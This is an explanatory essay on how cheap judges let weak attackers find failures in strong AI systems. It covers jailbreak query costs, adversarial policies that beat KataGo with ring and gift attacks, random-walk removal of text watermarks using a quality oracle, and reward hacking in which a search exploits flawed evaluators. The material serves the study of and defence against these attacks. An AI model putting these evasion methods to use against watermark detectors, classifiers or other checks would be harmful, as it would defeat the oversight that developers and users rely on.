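# How Cheap Judges Help Weak Attackers Find Failures in Strong AI Systems

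## What a judge is and why search needs one

A judge, or evaluator, is any procedure that scores or accepts an output. It can be a second AI model, a classifier, a test suite, the result of a game or a person reading. AI developers use judges to train language models, measure their progress and block dangerous answers from deployed models. People who want to make an AI system fail use judges too. Someone who could never build or outthink the system may still be able to try thousands of inputs on it and recognise the few that work. The best-known example of such an input is a jailbreak, which makes a model give help that its developer trained or guarded it to refuse. Something similar happens without an attacker when training rewards whatever a flawed judge accepts.

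Here, a "weak" system is less capable than a "strong" one at the task in question, as measured by some benchmark or result. The target is the system being searched for failures.

### The search loop

These searches all follow the same loop. A proposer suggests a candidate, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the searcher keeps the best candidates to use or to build the next round from. The proposer can be fairly weak as long as the judge is good.

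Mathematics offers the cleanest demonstrations, since nothing is being attacked and the "target" is just a computer that runs the candidate. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and an evaluator runs and scores each one. The language model is prone to making things up, but the evaluator discards programs that time out or give invalid output. The rest go into a database, and the next prompt shows the model two of the better ones and asks for an improvement. The team chose a fast model over a better one and drew about a million samples. One resulting program built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any mathematicians had found before.

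Running a weak model many times can make up for its lack of skill only if it produces a good answer at least occasionally, because a judge can only select from what is proposed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) tested AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, on 67 problems and compared a strong proposer with a model that cost roughly 15 times less per unit of input and 30 times less per unit of output. On one fairly simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but running it many times was still the most economical way to beat the best published bound, at a total cost of a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions.

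Having many candidates also doesn't help much without a judge. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports an experiment that drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. For many of the problems, only a few of the answers were correct. Taking the most common answer doesn't work when the correct one is rare, so a judge has to go through the candidates and recognise it.

### Two jobs for a weak judge

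An attacker uses a judge to identify which candidates worked and choose where to search next, and wastes effort on false leads if the judge is weak. A defender uses a judge to decide what a system may output, what earns reward in training or what raises an alarm. If the defender's judge is weak, the search can end up satisfying it without meeting the standard it is meant to enforce.

Suppose an attacker wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot whose operator runs a classifier on its output. Let U be the set of outputs that would really help the attacker, and let A be the set accepted by the classifier, which is the defender's judge. The attacker needs an output in both sets, U ∩ A. The classifier blocks any useful answer outside A. An answer in A but outside U reaches the attacker, but it is a refusal or a confident answer that is wrong or meaningless. The attacker can often tell whether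 an answer is in A, because it either appears or doesn't, but needs a judge to estimate whether it is in U.

Attackers and defenders may differ in how easily and accurately they can tell what they need to know about an output. This difference is called evaluation asymmetry. The two sides often need to know different things. An attacker has to recognise one successful attack, while a defender who wants to vouch for a system has to know that no attack would succeed. The defender's task is much harder, just as showing that a program has no security holes is harder than running a working exploit.

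Reward hacking means gaining score from a judge while doing worse on the task that the score should measure. The "attacker" may be an optimisation process with no intent. It makes variants and keeps the ones that score well, including some that do so only because the judge is wrong about them. These accepted errors, which pass the check but fail the intended task, are the outputs to worry about. Georgiev and colleagues saw this in their own experiments and call it a "cheating phenomenon", though it requires no dishonesty. Some conditions, such as a function being positive everywhere, are hard to check in full, and when an evaluator checked only separate points, the search exploited what the check missed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) had already collected 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers, and one of its four categories covers simulated evolution maximising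 a badly chosen measure in ways the experimenter never intended.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 1 candidate in 10,000 succeeds, then 10,000 tries give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Some batches of 10,000 contain two or three successes and others contain none, which is why the chance isn't 100%. Thirty thousand tries raise the chance to about 95%. A tester who stops after 100 tries has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and might conclude that the target is safe.

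Real tries are seldom independent. Fifty rewordings of one bad idea tend to fail together, and for some goals p may be zero with the available proposer, in which case no N is large enough. But a searcher who builds each round on the best result of the last can raise p as the search proceeds, so a good loop should succeed more often than the formula for blind sampling predicts.

### Why false positives matter so much

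The formula counts every successful candidate, even those the attacker can't identify. If only one of 10,000 candidates succeeds, someone still has to find it.

Give the attacker a cheap judge that catches 90% of real successes. It also makes false positives, meaning that it accepts some failures as successes. The share of accepted candidates that are real is the judge's positive predictive value. Writing s for the share of real successes that the judge catches and f for its false positive rate,

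positive predictive value = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

A million candidates at 1 in 10,000 contain 100 real successes, of which the judge accepts 90. The rest depends on f.

| False positive rate of the attacker's judge | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
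| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

With a 1% false positive rate, about 1 in 100 accepted candidates is real, and with a 0.01% rate, about half are. Catching every real success while keeping the 1% false positive rate would raise the share only from 0.9% to 1%. When successes are rare, a cheap judge's usefulness therefore depends mainly on its false positive rate. This gives a defender a reason to cause false positives deliberately by feeding the attacker convincing decoys.

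Defenders faced this base-rate problem first. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how well systems can detect computer break-ins, because break-ins are such a small part of the traffic.

Even the bad judge in the top row reduces the number of candidates the attacker must examine by some slower and more reliable method, from about 10,000 per real success to about 112. Whether 112 is manageable depends on the attacker's verification budget, which is the number of accepted candidates the attacker can check properly. An attacker can check thousands if each check only requires running a piece of code, but very few if each takes a week.

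More sampling won't help an attacker that has no second check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies models that keep drawing solutions to programming problems until one passes the tests, which act as the judge. Drawing more solutions makes it more likely that one passes, but not that the one that passes is correct, so the judge's false positives limit accuracy whatever the computing budget. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so they could not match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt however much they resampled. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

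That is probably less discouraging for weak attackers than it looks, because an attacker who recognises a dud can discard it and try the next candidate with little effort. The ceiling limits the attacker when each dud wastes a lot of effort or when the attacker can't recognise it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Cheap judges rely on the heuristic that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) connects this to search by noting that any check can be used to produce answers, by proposing candidates and testing each one. The extra work of producing an answer, compared with checking one, is therefore the work of searching.

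Factoring is the standard case where the heuristic holds. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published in September 2026, gives the two 135-digit prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number. Finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor for 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Anyone with a computer can check the factors at once by multiplying them. Earlier that month, the engineer Eric Lu had announced a factor of a smaller challenge number by posting 130 digits followed by "divides RSA-260", Scientific American reported. Nobody needed to trust Lu, because one division would show whether he was right. With primes of 1,000 digits, the example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), finding the factors becomes practically impossible, but checking them still takes a split second.

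A laboratory protocol is harder to check. A language model can write a page of instructions for making yeast produce a harmless protein within seconds. A reader can notice a missing step or an absurd temperature, but finding out whether the protocol works requires buying the reagents and running it, which takes days or weeks and some skill at the bench. If nothing grows, the fault may lie with the protocol or with the person who ran it. A second model can rate how plausible the protocol looks, but the first model is good at making protocols look plausible. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives a similar example. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

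The heuristic that checking is easier than generating is appealing partly because the textbook examples are selected from problems that have a quick check. For other problems, checking can be far harder. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. Language models don't reliably follow the heuristic either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites documented cases in which a model was better at generating than at checking. Experiments on removing watermarks from text test the heuristic on ordinary prose.

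Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, as is marking a program with thorough tests. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy only once a specification of correctness exists, and that a model's advantage at checking does not carry over to writing that specification. In a board game, the rules give the attacker a specification. An attacker who wants "useful" instructions has none, and a judge that relies on general impressions of quality can raise the average quality of what it selects without guaranteeing that any single item is right.

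### Scores, yes/no answers and silence

A judge's value to a searcher depends on how much each verdict reveals as well as on its accuracy. A searcher can use a score to tell whether a failed candidate came closer than the one before, whereas a yes/no answer shows only whether a candidate succeeded, and sometimes the target returns nothing.

Georgiev and colleagues noticed the difference in a problem about arranging cylinders so that all of them touch. The search went faster and further with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with a count of the pairs in contact, because the distance score rewarded each small move closer, while the count doesn't change until two cylinders touch.

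Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many more queries an attack needs when it loses access to the score. They altered photographs very slightly so that an image classifier would give each one a wrong label of their choosing. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned its probabilities for all labels, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned only the label. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the rate the paper quotes for one commercial image filter, the attack would cost about $28 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with only the label.

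Even so, 90% of the label-only attacks succeeded. Hiding the score is a weaker defence than it sounds because an attacker can estimate a score from labels alone. The researchers took an image that already had the wanted label, added random noise to it many times and counted how often the label survived. The label survives more often the deeper the image is inside the wanted category, so the count can serve as a score. The absolute figures are now out of date. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries. It calls attacks that use the score "score-based" and label-only attacks "decision-based".

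Language models show the same pattern. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat each reply as a signal that carries some number of bits, I, about whether an attack is succeeding. To bring the chance of error down to ε, they derive, an attacker needs about

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. At ε = 1%, a leak of 0.01 bits per reply means some 660 queries, and a leak of 0.1 bits means 66. The authors present this as a strict minimum, which can't be right at the extreme: a reply that gave away a yes/no fact completely would carry one bit and settle the question in a single query, where the formula demands nearly seven. For faint signals the scaling is sound, and their experiments on seven models bear it out. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Seeing the model's probabilities for each word as well cut that to about a hundred, and seeing its full written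 reasoning cut it to a few dozen. For jailbreaks the researchers counted any reply that a moderation classifier flagged as harmful, so those figures describe the cost of getting flagged text, which may or may not be of use to anyone.

The extra information helped only attacks that adapted each query to the replies so far. For those attacks, doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that just kept rewording their opening request needed far more queries, and the number no longer followed this pattern.

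An attacker who gets no feedback from the target can still use a substitute model as the judge. NIST describes transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute, searches it for failures and then tries them on the real target. Researchers used a shadow copy of the security company Proofpoint's email filter to evade the real one. The method depends on how closely the substitute's mistakes match the target's, which an attacker without feedback can't measure.

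## Weak Go programs that beat superhuman ones

KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked it. Anyone can download KataGo, so the researchers could search for weaknesses in it directly instead of using a substitute. They trained a much weaker program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, at a setting where KataGo plays far better than any human. The weaker program loses to human novices. Its way of playing is called an adversarial policy, which means one that makes a particular opponent play badly.

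In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and compete to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point beside it. The game ends when both players pass, and the rules determine the score. These rules give the attacker a nearly ideal judge. Scoring a game takes almost no computation and never produces a false positive, so the attacker needs no slower second check.

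### Training against a frozen target

KataGo learned Go by playing about 57 million games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move.

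The researchers froze one version of KataGo and had their own network play against it repeatedly. The network trained only on its own turns, so that it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. Its goal was to win by any margin. The attacker was weak at Go, but it looked ahead before each move, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

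Even an exact judge is little help to a player that always loses, and a network with random starting weights would lose nearly every game against full-strength KataGo. The researchers therefore used a curriculum. The KataGo project publishes its old versions, so the attacker started against a weak early one and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the newest version, the researchers gradually increased that opponent's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The attacker could also learn something from lost games, because its network was trained to make other predictions too, such as who would own each point of the board.

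The first attacker used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by luring KataGo into passing when behind under computer scoring rules. Human players would normally agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting, so some observers suspected that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the human-style options and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Since the score under those rules was not in doubt, people could dispute only the choice of rules.

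In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked newer versions of KataGo and ran into a problem with the judge. The score can be fooled unless the game has been played out, and their training runs cut off very long games and scored the board as it stood. One attacker learned to drag out its games until 59% of them reached the limit. It could have been winning in positions it would have lost if play had continued. Counting these games as losses reduced the share reaching the limit to 22%, and a heavier penalty reduced it to zero.

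### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues blocked the passing trick by changing KataGo's code so that the program could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. The passing attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. A new training run against the altered program produced a different attack, which also worked on the original.

The new attacker plays badly from the start and soon falls far behind. It builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. Then the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring with simple moves, such as capturing the stones inside it, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the attacker captures the ring. The researchers call this the cyclic attack.

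The attacking program won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched, the attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures rest on 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five positions in which KataGo had blundered and gave it a billion visits to find a correct move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

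Training this attacker took about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played, and about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The compute share is higher because the main use of compute was generating KataGo's moves in those games, while determining who won took essentially none. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker's network had about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

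One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the attacker easily. The attacker also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then used the ring attack without any computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, and won again after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap that would normally make the game hopeless. Because Pelrine understood the attack, he could also adapt it to beat Leela Zero, a different superhuman program. The attacker won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, probably in part because it kept predicting KataGo's moves.

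### Patching the hole

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program to avoid the trap, which even beginners can learn to do. He started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions taken from the attack. The original attacker won less and less often, and in May 2023 it lost all 50 test games against a version using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker, this time against the patched program, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

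Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. The table gives their figures for newly trained attackers. For comparison with the last column, an exact copy of the target would use 100% of the target's training compute and win half its games against the target. Each attacker's compute includes that of any earlier attacker it started from. The original attack appears at 10% instead of 14% because the later study estimated KataGo's training compute to be higher.

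| Defence | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice on attack positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| The same, to December 2023 (ring attack) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same, to December 2023 ("gift" attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
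| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly hands over two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing. After Wu added positions from both December attacks to the practice games, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to zero and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3%. But an older ring attacker needed only 293 more GPU-days of training to beat the patched version, about 0.7% of the compute used to train that version.

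In each round of the nine-round defence, the target trained against the latest attacker until it won nearly every game, and the attacker then trained against the improved target. The final target could beat all the earlier attackers, but it still lost to the ninth and to a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. All these attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and contents. A person who could beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but KataGo had to learn to beat each variant almost from scratch.

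Wu had suggested that the fault might lie in KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players. A retrained ring attacker still beat it 78% of the time, so this change of architecture does not remove the weakness. The attack used 467% as much compute as the transformer's training, mainly because the transformer had received so little training.

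*ResTNet* (2024) combines the two designs and reports that the original attacker's success rate fell sharply from an average of 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. Stopping an existing attacker is also weak evidence of robustness, because retrained attackers have often broken defences that stopped their predecessors.

The same pattern appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the attacker's success rate from 91% to 16%, but the attacker then found a different weak point.

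### Why playing better did not help

KataGo's average strength comes from its results against opponents much like itself. Its worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent it handles worst, and the two can move in opposite directions. Tseng and colleagues tracked their transformer and a comparison network through training, and both became stronger at Go but more vulnerable to the original ring attacker. Wang and colleagues similarly found that one of KataGo's earliest versions resisted a forerunner of the ring attack better than later versions did. They suspect that the early version made so many unnecessary defensive moves that some happened to save it.

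KataGo and its attacker trained with the same free and exact judge. But a win in self-play shows only that one copy of the program beat another copy with the same blind spots. If neither copy knows how to attack a ring, neither loses a game by forming one. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) demonstrates this problem in AlphaZero, the self-play method on which KataGo's training is based. It uses two small games for which perfect play is known. In some positions, the player to move should have lost but won the self-play game because the opponent also made mistakes. The result was recorded correctly, but it trained the network to overrate the position.

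A defender therefore has to look for the worst opponent deliberately, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round target at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't help. The last attacker in the series won 42% at 65,536 visits, so a tester who had seen only the earlier result might have wrongly concluded that extra search solved the problem. Progress in training was also hard to predict. The original attacker made little headway for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

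*GARIP* (2026) measures robustness with this kind of search, freezing a trained player and training a fresh opponent against it. In the board game Hex, played on an 11-by-11 board, the fresh opponents won 89–96% of games, whichever of the tested training methods the frozen player had used. The frozen players were already weak, however, so the result is less surprising than KataGo's.

Near-perfect play removes the weakness. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, and on the smallest boards KataGo already finds most of the best opening lines. A full-sized board has far too many possible games for near-perfect play.

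### What the attacker had in its favour

The target did not change during the million games, and the attacker lost only computing time when it was beaten. Someone probing a live service might lose their account or alert its operator long before making a million attempts. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the target while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defences took 282, so blocking a known attack took about 18 times less compute than finding the next one. The researchers conclude that the balance favours attackers. That is right for a frozen target, which can't adapt to the latest attack, but a defender who saw each new attack and could retrain quickly would probably do much better. Attackers also face a harder task with language models than in Go, and weak attackers often fail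 against much stronger models.

The published attacks may not work on today's KataGo either. The KataGo project released the first of its larger "b28" networks in May 2024, and Tseng and colleagues did not test them.

An attacker who can get a copy of the target, or of a similar system, can lose in private while developing an attack, and then needs few games to use it. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the ring attacks on the December 2023 version of KataGo, but succeeded with another on the third try, at 4,096 visits. Other players have used rings to beat FineArt, a program whose code and weights are not public.

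## Removing watermarks from text with a quality checker

In Go, the attacker could use the rules as an exact judge. Prose has no such rules, so someone trying to remove a watermark from a text has to rely on an approximate judge of writing quality.

A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer adds to a language model's output as it is generated. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several good options. In KGW, a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green" for the next token, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can check whether the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

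If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of m tokens should contain about γm green ones. A detector that counts K green tokens computes

z = (K − γm) / √(γ(1 − γ)m),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With half the vocabulary green, 200 tokens of ordinary text contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A text with 144 scores 6.2, which almost never happens by chance. The detector is the defender's judge, and its false positives are unwatermarked texts that it flags. A cutoff of 1.645 flags 5% of them, far too many for a teacher who checks hundreds of essays.

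*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives only certain changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits. A strong watermark would survive any change an attacker with limited computing power could make without greatly reducing the text's quality. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

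### The impossibility theorem

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. A student who asked a model for an essay can hand in any other essay that would get the same grade. The theorem therefore defines quality as how well a text answers the prompt, not how closely it resembles the original.

One assumption is that the attacker has a quality oracle, a judge that can tell whether an edited text is still as good an answer as the original. The other is that the attacker has a perturbation oracle, a source of small random edits. Each edit must have at least a fixed chance, c, of preserving quality. The edits must also mix well, which means that after enough of them the final text no longer depends on the starting text, just as the order of a well-shuffled deck doesn't depend on its original order.

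The attack then has four steps.

1. Measure the quality of the watermarked text.
2. Make a random edit.
3. Keep the new version if it is at least as good as the original, and otherwise return to the previous version.
4. Repeat until the edits have mixed.

This is a random walk through the good answers to the prompt. Where it ends depends on the prompt, the kind of edit and the quality standard, but not on the secret key, since none of the steps uses it. A detector with a false positive rate of f flags text unrelated to the key with a probability of at most f. If the walk is well mixed, the final text therefore escapes detection with a probability of about 1 − f.

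The attacker needs a good text that the detector does not flag, but can check only whether a text is good. Mixing makes up for this, because almost any good text that the attacker reaches independently of the key will be unflagged.

If the walk mixes after t accepted edits, the attacker has to try about t/c edits in total, or 2t if half of them preserve quality. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only about a (1 − f)/2 probability of success, because it assumes good mixing only for starting texts of at least median quality. Extending the assumption to nearly all starting texts raises the probability to close to 1 − f.

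The theorem gives no figure for t on real text. A standard bound makes it proportional to

1/(1 − g) × log(1/(πδ)).

Here π is the probability that a fully mixed walk ends at its least likely text, δ is the remaining error the attacker will tolerate, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the walk mixes more slowly. Formally, g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities. The number of good texts has a limited effect because it enters only through the logarithm. Even with 10^500 equally likely texts, the natural logarithm of 1/π is only about 1,150. But if the good texts form clusters with few edits leading between them, g is very close to 1 and the walk could take too long to be practical.

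### Why a weaker attacker without the key could succeed

The theorem matters for attackers whose own models are worse than the target, since an attacker with an equally good model and no watermark could simply write a new text. The weaker attacker starts with the strong model's text and needs only a weaker model to replace small parts of it and a judge to reject replacements that make the text worse.

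To check that their editing model was weaker than the model that wrote the watermarked text, Zhang and colleagues had it write 40 texts by itself and asked GPT-4 to compare each one with the watermarked version. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time. The researchers conclude that the quality checker was crucial to the attack, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the attack also began with a good text. Making the same edits without rejecting any would have isolated the quality checker's contribution.

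They justify the quality oracle with the heuristic that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so the watermarked model itself could serve as the judge. For this reason, they expect progress in AI to favour the attacker. In their thought experiment, a very capable model can follow any extra condition, even one so strict that only one good answer meets it. An attacker who asked for that answer would leave the model no freedom to add a watermark.

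When a prompt has only one acceptable answer, such as a set of equations with a single solution and a fixed format, the attacker has nothing to edit and there is no room for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues infer that wherever watermarking is possible, suitable edits probably exist too. This doesn't quite follow, because a model writing from scratch can produce any of the good answers, whereas an editor has to get from one to another through small changes that each leave the text good.

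### The results from 2023

The researchers had Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, write 200-token continuations of news articles, then tried the attack on them. They tested KGW and two other watermarks: Unigram, a variant designed to withstand a limited number of edits, and EXP, which leaves the model's overall distribution of text unchanged. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, compared the quality of the texts before and after it.

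| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | Quality after, from −1 (much worse) to +1 (much better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

All three averages ended below 1.645, partly because the researchers chose a walk long enough to bring them there. A detector with that cutoff would still have caught a good share of the KGW texts, since many individual texts score above the cutoff when the average is just below it. A detector with a cutoff strict enough for practical use, such as 4, would have missed most of them.

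The quality figures look better than they should. The scale counted only strong preferences, so a text that GPT-4 rated slightly worse scored zero. The averages also leave out texts that kept their watermark after the attack.

Zhang and colleagues still see some use for watermarks. Even a weak one can help keep AI-written text out of training data, or catch people who make little effort to avoid detection.

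### Testing the assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the theorem's assumptions hold in practice. They watermarked text from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with KGW and two newer schemes that take more account of context. The prompts ranged from a bare request for a 500-word story to one that specified the characters, the setting and most of the plot. The researchers tried seven kinds of edit, from replacing single words to paraphrasing whole documents, and allowed 100 to 1,000 steps depending on the size of the edit.

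Harel-Canada and colleagues could not calculate how fast the walks mixed, because the matrix of step probabilities is far too large, so they tested whether a walk's starting point was still recognisable. They gave a language model two original answers to the same prompt and an edited text, and asked which original the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would be right only half the time. They checked about ten versions from each walk, asked about each one twice with the originals swapped, and counted the test as a failure if a single answer was wrong. Llama 3.1 passed all but 53 of the 4,555 tests. GPT-4o resolved all but four of those, and a reasoning model, o3-mini, resolved the rest. Every starting point was therefore still identifiable, and none of the walks had mixed fully.

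To test the quality oracle, the researchers collected 795 human judgements of whether an edited text was at least as good as the original. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on such judgements, scored 77.4%. The paper's abstract reports this as accuracy, but the body reports it as an F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted texts that are good) and recall (the share of good texts that the judge accepts). It can be higher or lower than accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that are correct.

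F1 is also a questionable measure of a judge's value to this attacker. If the judge rejects a good edit, the attacker can usually just try another, but accepting a bad edit damages the text. The judge with the best F1 score had a precision of 74.5%, while a version of Llama 3.1 without special training reached 84.6%, despite an F1 score of only 66.9%. A strict judge like that might suit the attacker better, unless it rejected so many edits that the walk got stuck. The attacks used neither judge. Running GPT-4o at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model (a model trained to predict human preference), which had a precision of 65.7%.

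The attacks removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average. Ten volunteers then compared a sample of the successful results with the originals, without knowing which was which, and judged only about 40% of the results to be at least as good as the originals. Adjusting for this reduces the average success rate to 10.5%.

That average covers 21 combinations of watermark and editing method, some of which never worked. A real attacker would try to pick the best method. After human review, the most successful method removed the watermark in 18%, 23% or 49% of cases, depending on the watermarking scheme. These figures are rough because each is based on a review of 20 texts, but they describe the threat better than the average does.

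The attack also failed more often because the attacker couldn't check for the watermark. Some walks removed the watermark and then returned to text that the detector would flag. If the attacker could have consulted the detector and stopped each walk at the lowest detector score, the average success rate before human review would have been 36.4% instead of 26.1%.

A more basic obstacle to mixing may be that small edits cannot connect some good texts without passing through bad ones, in which case no number of steps would be enough. Harel-Canada and colleagues ask how anyone could turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits while keeping every intermediate version good. The story would probably be a muddle halfway through. Larger edits or temporary drops in quality might get around this, but the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who accepts such drops.

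### When the origin is recognisable but the watermark is gone

A walk may remove the watermark before it has mixed. Full mixing would erase every trace of the original text, including its subject, structure and characters' names, but the attacker only has to disturb the statistical pattern that the detector measures.

In one of the hardest cases in the origin test, an essay on space exploration had gone through 108 sentence-level edits, and GPT-4o could not tell which of two originals it came from. The researchers point out that a person would have known at once, because the essay still ended with a section on NASA's Artemis programme. But a mention of Artemis gives a detector little information about how many green tokens the rest of the essay contains.

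In three of the study's 21 combinations, the attack removed the watermark more than half the time, and in one of them it succeeded 75% of the time. Yet the same kinds of edit left the text's origin recognisable in every test. The origin test is good evidence against the theorem's assumption of fast mixing, but weak evidence of whether a particular watermark survives.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the original theorem, identifies the point at which a watermark must fail. It treats a watermark as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size q and proves that no detector can stay reliable once an attacker independently changes more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. For a string of bits, the limit is one half, because flipping each bit with a probability of one half produces a purely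 random string, which contains no information about the original. The paper also shows that codes exist that survive any smaller fraction of changes, so the limit is exact.

This proof doesn't need a quality oracle or a walk that mixes. Its limit applies to the encoded symbols, and practical schemes may fail well before reaching it, so the proof doesn't mean that changing half the words removes a text watermark. Francati and colleagues tested the idea on a recent image watermark. A single routine edit changed about half of the hidden bits and consistently erased the watermark, though the picture looked the same as before. They note that removing a watermark from text is usually harder because it tends to take extensive changes.

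### Program code

In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a reliable quality oracle for program code may not exist. The quality of a program depends on what it does when it runs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, and Rice's theorem extends this limit to nearly every other question about what programs do.

Rice's theorem rules out a judge that is right about every program, but an attacker only needs one that is right about small edits to a single program, and the attacker can reject any edit that looks doubtful. The practical argument is stronger, because testing a program thoroughly can take as much computation as writing it. One existing method uses a capable model to generate about 50 alternative solutions and 100 test cases for each task. An attacker who had to do this at every step of a long walk would be better off writing the program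 from scratch.

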